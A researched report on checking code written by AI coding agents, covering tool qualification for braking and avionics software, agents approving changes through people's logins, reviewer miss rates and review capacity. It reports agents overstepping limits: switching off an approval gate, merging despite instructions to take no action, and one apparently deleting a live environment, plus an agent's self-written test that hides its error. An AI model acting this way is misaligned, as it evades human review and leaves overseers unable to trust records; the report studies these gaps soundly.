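Suppose the anti-lock braking controller in a car runs every 5 milliseconds. When a wheel-speed sensor fails, the controller may use the last good reading for at most 50 milliseconds before it switches to a fallback. An engineer asks a coding agent to implement this requirement. The agent mistakes the 50 for a number of cycles, so the controller relies on the old reading for 250 milliseconds. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 7.5 metres in that time instead of 1.5. The agent also writes a test that expects the switch after 50 cycles, and the test passes. (The case is invented, but braking functions often have ASIL D requirements.)

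If the company treats the agent as the developer, someone else has to check the change. A reviewer who compares the code with the requirement and knows the cycle time can spot the mistake. The agent's test won't catch it because the test contains the same misreading. If the prompter checks the change, whether they catch the mistake depends on where it came from. A prompter who typed "hold for 50" without a unit may read the code and find what they expected. The company would also have to explain why it considers the agent competent to do ASIL D work.

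If the company treats the agent as a tool, the engineer who prompted it is the developer. The agent can put an error into the braking software, so its classification depends on whether later steps would catch the wrong delay. The company can argue for TCL1, under which the agent needs no qualification, if a second engineer reviews the code against the requirement and a tester who has not seen the code cuts the sensor signal and measures the time to the fallback.

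If the company replaces the second engineer with an AI reviewer and keeps only the agent's own test, it has to show that the AI reviewer would catch mistakes like this one. The AI reviewer also needs its own classification, because it is a tool that could fail to detect an error. Without strong evidence, both tools are classified as TCL3, and the company has to qualify both for ASIL D work to avoid one engineer's review and a test on the controller.

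The answer is clearer if the agent is treated as a tool, but under both interpretations the safe route includes a second engineer and a test derived from the requirement. The agent saves much more time on writing code than on verifying it. In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) tried to automate more of the process. They had language models write C++ code for an adaptive cruise control system, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, and used feedback from static checks, tests and simulation to improve the code. The argument for TCL1 gets stronger as more of those checks come from people working directly from the requirements.

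### Regulators and new standards

Existing aviation guidance makes no exception for AI-written code. The FAA circular *AC 20-115D*, which recognises DO-178C, applies to developers of airborne software in general. Its European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, states that an applicant using DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the software's level.

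Much of the newer work on AI in aviation concerns AI that runs on the aircraft rather than AI that helps write conventional code. The first AI rules proposed by EASA, the European regulator, cover systems based on supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leave generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposal would also bar safety-related AI systems from continuing to learn in service and would initially limit how critical their functions can be. These limits don't apply to a coding agent on a developer's computer, but EASA would probably have similar doubts about an unverified tool that kept changing.

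Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows that EASA handles AI tools in a separate workstream, within a phase that runs from 2024 to 2027. In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA proposes that each area of aviation use a risk-based filter to decide which AI tools need qualification. The effort should depend on the safety risk and on how much the organisation relies on the tool. The paper mentions tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified", so EASA appears to be extending the existing logic of tool qualification to AI.

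Certifiers are also keeping people involved. The TIC Council (2026), which represents testing, inspection and certification companies, wants its members to be free to use new technology in their assessments but calls keeping a human in the loop a core principle. This is unsurprising, since its members sell human expertise. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about development in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, arguing that accepting AI-written code with minimal review "offers no path to certification" under DO-178C, IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. They propose verifying the code mathematically and describe their own results as a step towards certification.

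More specific rules are being developed. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion* (2026) lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on how to classify and qualify AI tools. It also lists ED-324, an aviation standard planned for the end of 2026, which mainly concerns machine learning inside aeronautical products. The advice in ELISA's workshop slides is to keep a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

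## Whether the author and the approver are really two parties

An approval gate can distinguish between accounts, but not between the people using them. According to Adam Manji's *Who Approved This?* (2026), an approval on GitHub, a widely used code-hosting site, consists of an account, the version of the code it applies to, a state such as "approved", and a time. If the rule requires approval from someone other than the author, the gate checks that the approving account isn't the one that opened the pull request. This works as long as each account belongs to one person and nobody else uses it. But a developer can let a coding agent work through their login, and the agent can then open, approve and merge pull requests in the developer's name.

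### Four ways to approve the same change

Suppose Anna asks a coding agent to add discount codes to an online shop's checkout. The gate requires one approval from an account other than the author's. Ben is a developer on her team.

| Who approves | Accounts the gate sees | Independent people |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | The agent's and Anna's | One |
| Ben | The agent's or Anna's, and Ben's | Two |
| A second agent that Anna runs | Two agents' | One at most |
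| An agent using Ben's login | The agent's or Anna's, and Ben's | One or two |

Anna can approve the change only if the agent has its own account. If the agent used her login, the gate counts her as the author and blocks her approval. Anna has done the same work in both cases, so the result depends only on which login the agent used.

Ben's own approval is the only one that reliably involves two people, and even then Ben has to examine the change.

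A second agent may find faults that Anna missed. GitHub now lets companies count its AI reviewer's approval, according to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). But Anna controls the second agent and can rerun it until it approves, so its approval offers little protection against her. She may also not have read the code.

When an agent approves a change through Ben's login, two people are involved if Ben read the change and told the agent to submit the approval. If he left the decision to the agent, Anna is the only person involved, but GitHub's record looks the same in both cases.

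### Is the prompter a second party?

One view is that Anna is a real check on the agent, because she decides whether to accept code that she didn't write. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) sorted 29,585 pull requests by who started the work and who merged it. For three of the tools, Cursor, Devin and Copilot, agents started at least 96 per cent of the pull requests, but automated accounts merged fewer than 0.1 per cent. Chung and Hassan compare the agent to a junior teammate who does much of the work but has almost no authority to merge it.

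The study's data can't show whether the person who merged a change had read it. The study also identified agents by account type and login name, so an agent working through a developer's login would count as a human.

The other view is that Anna is in effect the author. GitLab's *Composite identity* says that, for compliance purposes, prompting an AI is "equivalent to writing the code yourself". GitLab therefore names the prompter as the author of a pull request that an agent opens. A separate guide for GitLab's own developers, *Composite Identity*, explains the practical reason for this. If the agent's account were the author, the prompter could approve the change alone.

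Which view is right depends on the kind of fault. If the agent's code applies a discount twice, Anna may well notice. If she forgot to tell the agent that discounts don't apply to gift cards, she will probably forget it again when she reads the code. And if she wants to give a friend free goods, she can ask for code that does it and then approve that code. Her review is useful, but it is closer to an author checking their own work than to a second approval.

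### What GitHub blocks, and for which agents

Like GitLab, GitHub prevents the person who prompted its own agent from supplying a required approval. It needs an extra rule to do this because Copilot's cloud agent opens pull requests under its own name. If a repository requires approvals, the prompter's approval doesn't count and another reviewer must approve, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*.

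GitHub's Copilot agent can't approve or merge its own pull requests, according to *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber's (2026) study of the documentation for four coding agents. It can push code only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/", according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. By default, a person must also give permission before GitHub's automated workflows run on the agent's code, because workflows may have access to secrets. Administrators have been able to turn off this requirement since March 2026, as GitHub announced in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*.

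However, Farrag and Saber also found that the Copilot app has an "agent merge" option, which lets a Copilot session fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it once GitHub's rules permit. The agent still needs the required approvals, but a person doesn't have to do the merge.

The same limits apply to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex when they run as agents inside GitHub, according to GitHub's *About third-party coding agents*. The limits don't cover an agent that a developer runs on their own computer while logged in to GitHub as themselves. GitHub attributes that agent's actions to the developer. The gate still refuses an approval from the account that opened the pull request, but if the agent approves a colleague's pull request, that counts as the developer's approval. If the developer is an administrator, the agent can also change the gate's settings.

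Some coding agents have built-in limits. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, rather than the developer, reviews the agent's actions. According to Farrag and Saber, this model by default blocks the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no human has approved. Anthropic's *Permission modes* warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Neither block clearly covers approving a colleague's pull request, and the model may have trouble telling whether a human approved a change if another agent submitted the approval through a person's login.

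### The Bashi AI audit

Bashi AI is a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. Its engineering team is Manji, the technical lead, and two engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account. One of these sessions reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit and planned to use approvals from someone other than the author as evidence of change control.

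Manji studied all 786 pull requests that Bashi AI merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. For each one, Manji checked GitHub's records to see whether the exact version merged had passed a test and been approved by a non-author before the merge. Manji then searched the saved transcripts of the agent sessions for commands that approved or merged code, and matched them to events in GitHub's records. A hand check of 30 matches found one error.

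From 3 October the gate stayed on, and all 263 merges into the main branch (excluding those from a bot that updates outside packages) passed Manji's check. Of these, 192 had a valid approval from an engineer's account. The other 71, or 27 per cent, relied only on an approval that an agent session had submitted through Manji's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also had markers showing that an agent had worked on them. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached the live product.

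Manji made some of the decisions on the 71 changes and had a session pass them on, left others to the sessions, and kept no record of which was which. The number of changes that a second person judged could be anywhere from none to 71.

The 192 approvals from engineers' accounts are uncertain too, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. One engineer reported that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, while the engineer checked their findings and decided whether to approve. Just after the study period, this engineer approved two pull requests on condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both were merged without the fix.

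The self-audit is limited because Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, managed the two engineers who answered the survey, and used Claude to help analyse the data and draft the paper. No outside auditor has assessed the evidence, and the company can't release its code or transcripts. But the main finding is unflattering to Bashi AI, so there is little reason to suspect exaggeration. The 27 per cent figure comes from two weeks at a company with three engineers and is no guide to the rate elsewhere, though any team whose agents approve changes through people's logins will have the same gap in its records.

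### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

An agent with a person's permissions may also be able to change a live system directly, without a pull request. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that this had happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to a summary in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system used by customers was down for 13 hours.

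The Financial Times also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. According to The Decoder's account of the report, the engineers involved didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon disputes much of this. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". But TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

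The two accounts differ on whether the AI was to blame, but both are consistent with nobody else having had to approve its actions. After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access (access to live systems), which suggests that the engineer could previously get that access without review. The role may have been too broad, and Kiro may also have been able to use it without a second person's approval.

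Amazon also told CRN that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). That request goes to the person using Kiro, so granting it is like Anna approving her own agent's change. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, recommends that teams treat code review and approval of an agent's actions as separate checks, and that they agree on agents' permissions instead of leaving the choice to each developer.

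### Separate identities, signatures and settings

Manji mainly proposes giving agents their own GitHub identities and reserving approval credentials for people. Separate identities aren't enough, because on GitHub an account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews. The gate should therefore require approval from a code owner, someone listed in a file as responsible for that part of the code, and the file should list only people. Agents could still comment on changes and merge them. At Bashi AI, this would have held up all 71 merges until a person approved them, provided no agent could use that person's login. Manji hasn't tested the proposal, and three days after the study ended the agents were still using the lead's account.

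Giving an agent its own account also creates a loophole. If a gate only compares accounts, Anna can approve her agent's work. GitHub prevents this for the agents it hosts, but a team that sets up its own bot account needs another safeguard. It could require two human approvals, as SLSA's top level does when an agent uploads a change under its own identity.

GitLab avoids the problem by combining the agent and the prompter in a single access token. The agent can do only what both of them have permission to do, and the prompter remains the author of the pull request. From version 19.3, the audit log lists the agent as acting "on behalf of" the prompter. This approach doesn't work for scheduled tasks, which have no prompter.

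Signed commits help establish who wrote the code. A commit is a saved set of changes, and its cryptographic signature ties it to the holder of a particular key. According to Farrag and Saber, Copilot's cloud agent signs its commits, lists the prompter as co-author and links each commit to a log of the session. An investigator can then trace a faulty line to the agent and the person who assigned the task. But if an agent can use Anna's key, its commits will carry her signature. A signature also can't show that anybody reviewed the code. Farrag and Saber found that GitHub's audit log can mark an actor as an AI agent but has no field to record what an approver assessed.

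These measures do little if agents can switch the gate off. Before 3 October, Bashi AI's agents did so repeatedly, mostly under a recorded emergency procedure. On 29 September, for example, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the rule ten seconds later. Manji recommends that the company let only people change these settings and log every change with its reason.

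The rules also need to cover every branch where the company wants evidence of review. On 14 October, one agent merged seven pull requests into unprotected working branches in 58 seconds, six of them with approvals for earlier versions. The gate on the main branch then required a new approval for the combined change.

Written instructions are a poor substitute for technical limits. In August, an agent merged two pull requests despite explicit instructions to do research and take no action. Bashi AI later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, but 35 of them existed only as text that an agent could ignore.

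## What human reviewers find and how their scrutiny changes

A second person who actually reviews a change still often misses its faults. In one experiment with two planted security flaws, 79 per cent of the reviewers without special instructions missed one flaw and 97 per cent missed the other. Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code, but on GitHub, people who regularly review it approve more and comment less as they gain experience. It isn't clear whether the code has improved or the reviewers have become less careful.

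### From inspection meetings to everyday review

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described a formal way for a group to check a program. Participants had defined roles, met to go through the design or code, and sorted the errors into categories so that developers could learn to make fewer of them. Fagan reported substantial improvements in quality and productivity.

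In an early experiment, 59 experienced professionals looked for errors in a small program using seven methods, and inspection did about as well as testing on a computer. Individual results varied enormously, and the best results for the cost came from pairs who tested the program separately and then pooled what they had found.

Most organisations have since dropped the meeting. A reviewer now usually reads the changed lines alone, when they have time. Bacchelli and Bird studied this lighter kind of review at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013). They observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers, and classified hundreds of review comments. People reviewed mainly to find defects, but the reviews turned out to be less about defects than expected. Reviews also help teams share knowledge and keep track of each other's work.

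The pattern is similar in open-source projects, where about three quarters of the changes that developers make during review improve maintainability, for example by giving something a clearer name, and the rest affect what the program does.

These findings don't show what share of defects reviewers miss, because a review without defect comments may mean that the reviewer missed the defects or that there weren't any. Bavota and Russo (2015) cite research in which parts of a program with more reviewed changes needed fewer fixes after release. This suggests that review helps, but careful teams may both review more and write better code.

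### An experiment with two planted flaws

To measure a miss rate, researchers have to know where the faults are, so they usually plant them. For *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) put two well-known kinds of security flaw into a code change and asked 150 people to review it online. One was an error message that contained sensitive information, and the other was the use of MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break quickly, to protect passwords. Most participants were software engineers, and 65 per cent said they reviewed code daily.

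Braz and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group simply reviewed the change. The other three had instructions to focus on security, and two of those also had a checklist, one general and the other tailored to the change.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the error message | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
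| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instructions roughly tripled the share of reviewers who found the weak password protection. Braz and colleagues summarise the instructions' effect as an eightfold increase in the chance of finding a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. The checklists made no statistically significant difference beyond the instructions, even when one of their items pointed to the flaw.

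The instructions have a large effect compared with adding reviewers. If reviewers missed faults independently, it would take about four uninstructed reviewers to match one with the security instructions on the password flaw, and about 20 on the error message. The 20 is a very rough estimate because only one uninstructed person found the error message fault.

Many reviewers who missed the password flaw said they lacked the knowledge to spot it. Others had been focusing on something else, such as the structure of the code. Instructions can redirect a reviewer's attention but can't supply missing knowledge, and 39 per cent of the reviewers given only instructions still missed the flaw.

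These rates may not match those in a company. The participants were reviewing a stranger's code in return for a five-dollar donation to charity, and 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment didn't finish it. Colleagues who know the program and will have to maintain it might do better. But the participants had only one change to read, and Braz and colleagues asked them to take it seriously.

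In another experiment, 30 hired developers searched a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

### What reviewers say about AI-written code

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Each respondent answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests written mainly by AI. Nearly half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests.

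About 65 per cent of survey respondents had less initial trust in the AI-written changes, and 61 per cent said they required more evidence before approving them. If part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time, 44 per cent said they would block approval of an AI-written change until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19 per cent for a human-written change.

Respondents also differed in what they accepted as enough evidence depending on whether a human or an AI wrote the code. For human-written code, the most common answer was tests that covered the risky behaviour (41 per cent). For AI-written code, 24 per cent chose tests, and 55 per cent wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves. Relying less on tests makes sense if the agent also wrote them, as in the braking example.

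Of the respondents who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 41 per cent said the AI lacked project context, such as business rules or earlier design decisions. Another common complaint was that the code looked right but wasn't. Half of the respondents would ask the person who prompted the AI about difficult logic in its code, while 71 per cent would ask the author of human-written code.

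The survey measured what people say they do. Respondents saw the question about human-written code first and the one about AI-written code directly below it, which may have encouraged them to give different answers. Rahman and colleagues could not check whether the stricter respondents found more faults.

### What they do when they review it

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the original code before October 2021, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw the same passage without one.

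Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60 per cent when it was more complex. Their eyes moved across it in steps of about the same length, which suggests they read it in similar detail. Khojah and colleagues had planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

Fourteen participants used the prompt shown in the label, some as background and some as a requirement to check the code against. A reviewer can check code against a prompt somewhat as a payment clerk checks a payment against an invoice, but the prompt may contain the prompter's own mistake.

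*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) measured missed defects. In the study, 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected a suggested revision. The revision was either correct or incorrect, the code was simple or complex, and the label credited either a person or an AI. Participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect.

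This is the most direct evidence on whether people are more careful with AI-written code, and it gives little reason to think the label makes them better at rejecting bad revisions. But accepting or rejecting one suggestion is a much smaller task than reviewing a pull request, and a label can't reproduce other differences between human and AI code, such as length or style. Rahman and colleagues describe a smaller study in which 28 students put more effort into checking and repairing AI-written code, and did it better, when they knew AI had written it. So a label may help when people have to repair the code themselves.

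*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub projects that at least 100 users had starred (bookmarked). About 61 per cent had no recorded review. Of the rest, 59 per cent had only AI reviewers, 10 per cent only human reviewers and 31 per cent both.

The 61 per cent figure sounds worse than it is, because the projects differ. In projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 29 per cent of the agent-written ones had no review, compared with 35 per cent of the human-written ones. Summed across these projects, Duma and colleagues' counts show that at least one person took part in reviewing 30 per cent of the agent-written pull requests and 31 per cent of the human-written ones.

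The content of the comments differed more. About 26 per cent of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 2 per cent on human-written changes. The remaining comments included brief ones such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so a human comment doesn't show that anyone examined the code.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* that human reviewers exchanged 11.8 per cent more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. Reviewers may be more careful with AI-written code, or it may need more correction.

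### Approval rises with experience

Reviewers who start out suspicious of AI-generated code may become less so over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. These reviewers submitted a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. Most of the pull requests came from Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor.

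Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order, divided them into ten groups from earliest to latest, and pooled the matching groups.

| Stage of experience | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (%) | 27.9 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 28.1 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Changes requested (%) | 11.2 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 5.6 |

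The remaining reviews contained comments without a decision, so the low approval rates don't mean that reviewers refused most of the changes. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose for 52 per cent of reviewers, fell for 28 per cent and didn't change for 20 per cent.

Reviewers also wrote less. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the average number of words fell from 18.6 to 13.5. The drop was concentrated among reviewers whose approval rate had risen by more than ten percentage points. Those with stable approval rates commented about as much as before.

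Yu and colleagues treat the fall in comments as evidence that people were inspecting the code less. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a reviewer can approve a change without writing anything, while the other two kinds of review normally come with a comment. If people approve more often for any reason, the average number of comments will probably fall.

Meanwhile, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' changes 30.7 per cent of the time and human-written ones 37.8 per cent of the time. By June, the human rate had fallen to 29.1 per cent, about ten percentage points below the rate for agents. It fell further in July, but only 207 reviews were available for that month. The decline makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient about all changes. However, these are monthly averages, and the people involved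 may have changed between months.

The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller over the period, so an easier workload per change doesn't explain the rise. Yu and colleagues also found that approval was more closely associated with a reviewer's experience than with the date, though the two are hard to separate because reviewers gain experience over time.

The increase was clearest for Copilot, at 9.1 percentage points between the earlier and later halves. Devin's was 3.8 points, and the estimates for Codex and Cursor were close to zero and very uncertain. But among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Devin and Codex. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, since approval of all three would be unlikely to rise if only one agent had improved. All the main agents received updates during 2025, though, so they may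 all have improved.

### Earned trust, workload or habit

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. The reviewers may have trusted the agents' code more because they had learned from experience that it was usually good. They may have had too many changes to review and approved some to clear the queue. Or they may have fallen into the habit of approving after seeing many changes without problems.

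Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habit combined with a growing workload, because comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that someone who had only become more trusting would approve more but keep inspecting as closely. That seems too strict, since it is reasonable to spend less time checking a source that has proved reliable, as people do with experienced colleagues.

The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that could be time in a queue, so the increase doesn't show whether reviewers spent more or less time reading.

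The missing piece is the quality of the code. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes at the start and another 100 six months later. The reviewer approves every change in which they don't find a fault. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Faulty changes | Faults caught | Changes approved | Faulty changes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 30 | 70 | 10 |
| Later: better agent, equally careful reviewer | 20 | 15 | 85 | 5 |
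| Later: same agent, less careful reviewer | 40 | 15 | 85 | 25 |

In both later cases, the reviewer approves 85 changes and objects to 15, so the review records look the same. But five faulty changes get through in one case and 25 in the other. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to find out how many of the approved changes were faulty.

One way is to follow the code after release. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) recommends long-term studies that link the evidence available during a review to later defects and maintenance work. A company could also plant known faults in some pull requests, as Braz and colleagues did, and count how many its reviewers catch. It would have to remove any missed faults before release.

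The answer affects what the company should do. If reviewers have too much work, it needs to give them fewer changes to read. If they approve out of habit, it could follow Yu and colleagues' suggestion to rotate reviewers and have someone re-examine changes after a long run of approvals. If the agents' work justifies the trust, rotation mostly replaces reviewers who know an agent's weaknesses with reviewers who don't. Coding agents have improved a lot since 2025, so some of the extra trust would be justified now even if it wasn't then.

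### When each checker relies on the other

A second check can also make both parties less careful. An author who knows a colleague will read the code may test it less, and a reviewer may assume the author has tested it properly. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 53 per cent of respondents said they sometimes relied on a human author's reasoning when checking difficult logic. Only 15 per cent said they would trust AI output because it passed its tests.

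In Braz and colleagues' experiment, three of the uninstructed participants who missed the password flaw said that finding it wasn't their responsibility. One of them assumed there would be "some separate security assessment", but there was none.

The author and reviewer would have to become considerably less careful to cancel the benefit of a good reviewer. In the earlier example, the author left faults in 10 changes out of 100 and the reviewer missed 30 per cent of them, so 3 got through. Suppose relying on each other raises the number of faulty changes to 15 and the reviewer's miss rate to 50 per cent. Then 7.5 get through on average, which is much worse than 3 but still better than the 10 with no reviewer. If the miss rate rises to 70 per cent, 10.5 get through, and the company would have been better off without the review.

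With a weak reviewer, a much smaller increase in the author's mistakes cancels the benefit of review. At the 79 per cent miss rate for the password flaw, that happens if the author makes about 27 per cent more mistakes because of the review. A company that adds an approval step without giving reviewers the time or knowledge to use it could therefore make its software slightly worse.

A person who prompts a coding agent may skip reading its code because a colleague will review it, while the colleague assumes that the prompter has read it. A simple countermeasure is to make the prompter state what they checked. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 34 per cent of respondents considered an explicit statement of ownership, such as "I can explain and maintain this change", among the most useful things to receive with an AI-written change, compared with 16 per cent for human-written changes.

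Other professions also rely on second checks, but their experience applies only partly to code review. When two nurses check a high-risk medicine independently, each works out the dose from the prescription without seeing the other's answer. Seeing that answer first would make it easier to agree with. A code reviewer always sees the author's answer, because it is the code under review. The closest equivalent is to write part of the logic again and compare the results, which 21 per cent of Rahman and colleagues' respondents said they did for difficult AI-written code.

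Approvals meant to prevent bribery are less comparable to code review, because they depend on whether a second official would refuse to go along with a corrupt decision, not on whether an honest reviewer would notice a mistake.

### Reading an AI's verdict first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It could lead a code reviewer to trust the agent that wrote the code, or an AI reviewer that has already commented on it. The second could arise often on GitHub, since about a third of the reviewed agent changes in Duma and colleagues' data had both human and AI reviewers.

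The evidence is mixed on whether people review code differently when they believe AI wrote it. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which people looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written the change. That could be dangerous if the machine also wrote the tests. But Singh and colleagues did not find support for an effect of AI labels on whether people accepted incorrect revisions, and respondents in Rahman and colleagues' study were more suspicious of AI than of their coworkers.

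Earlier comments don't necessarily distract reviewers, either. In an experiment with 85 developers, some saw an existing comment about a bug before they started reviewing. If it was a kind of bug that reviewers don't normally look for, they were more likely to find another one like it. The comment didn't make them less likely to find other kinds. An AI reviewer's comments could likewise alert the human to kinds of bugs they would otherwise overlook.

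A clean verdict from the AI is riskier than a comment because it gives the human a reason to stop looking. Companies can avoid this by hiding the AI's verdict until the human has recorded their own findings, then combining the two. This resembles the method that worked best in the experiment with 59 professionals, where pairs searched separately before pooling their results. Hiding the verdict takes more of the human's time than starting from the AI's comments, so it probably makes sense only for changes where a missed fault would be expensive.

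## When agents write code faster than people can review it

A team's review capacity is the number of reviewers times the hours each spends reviewing times the number of lines each can read carefully in an hour. Coding agents produce more code without increasing any of these factors. At one software company, the number of pull requests tripled in about a year while the number of reviewers grew by half. By the end, almost a third of the changes had no human review.

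### How fast people can read code

The best-known figures come from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product for ten months. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* covers 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line in changes longer than 200 lines. The article recommends reviewing at most 400 lines at once, no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. It concludes that anyone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code.

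The analysis comes from SmartBear, which sells the review tool that Cisco used. It counts only the defects that reviewers found, and nobody knows how many they missed. Large changes may also have fewer faults per line because they contain long repetitive passages. The totals average 1,280 lines per review, so Cisco's developers can't have kept to these limits very often, unless a few enormous changes raised the average.

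Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied two sets of programs (371 and 246) from developers who followed a method for checking their own work. After allowing for differences in ability, they found that reviewing 200 lines an hour or less was effective. Developers who read at that rate found more than half of the defects, so a careful reader can still miss many defects.

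These developers had written the code themselves, so someone reading an agent's code for the first time may need to go slower. Lines are also a crude measure, since 200 lines of renamed variables take less thought to review than 200 lines of payment logic. But 200 lines an hour is reasonable for a rough calculation.

### A team with three times too much code

Suppose ten engineers each spend two hours a day on review. This is fairly generous. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at Microsoft, and the median respondent reviewed code for 6 to 10 hours a week. The team's capacity is:

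10 reviewers × 2 hours × 200 lines an hour = 4,000 lines a day

If the team's agents submit 12,000 lines a day, it can respond in several ways:

- It reads 4,000 lines carefully and merges the other 8,000, two thirds of the total, unread.
- It insists on reading everything carefully, and the queue grows by 8,000 lines a day. After a five-day week, the queue holds 40,000 lines, or ten days of reading.
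- It reads everything in the time available, at 600 lines an hour. That is three times the careful rate and faster than even SmartBear recommends.
- It triples the time for review to six hours a day each, which leaves little time for anything else.

Most teams probably do some of each. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people checking AI output, suggests that this is sensible from the reviewer's point of view. When attention is scarce, the best policy in the model is to check only the riskier items and to spend less effort even on those. Telling overloaded reviewers to be more careful therefore won't work unless they also get more time or less code.

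### Why delays start before the team runs out of time

Reviews slow down well before agents write more code than the team can review, because changes arrive unevenly. Three may arrive at once after a quiet hour, so some have to wait even though the reviewer had spare time earlier.

The simplest queueing formula assumes one reviewer, changes that arrive at random, and review times that vary a lot. If S is the average time a review takes and ρ is the load, meaning the share of the reviewer's available time that the work requires, then:

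average time from submission to finished review = S / (1 − ρ)

For reviews that take half an hour on average, this gives:

| Load | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of review time until the review is finished | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 50 |

Raising the load from 80 to 95 per cent adds less than a fifth to the work but quadruples the wait. The table includes only hours when the reviewer is available, so ten hours takes a working week if the reviewer is available for two hours a day.

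Delays are shorter when ten reviewers share a queue, because whoever is free can take the next change, but they still climb steeply near full load. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) found the same pattern in a simulation with two reviewers. The single-reviewer figures are more accurate when only one person knows a part of the program well enough to review it.

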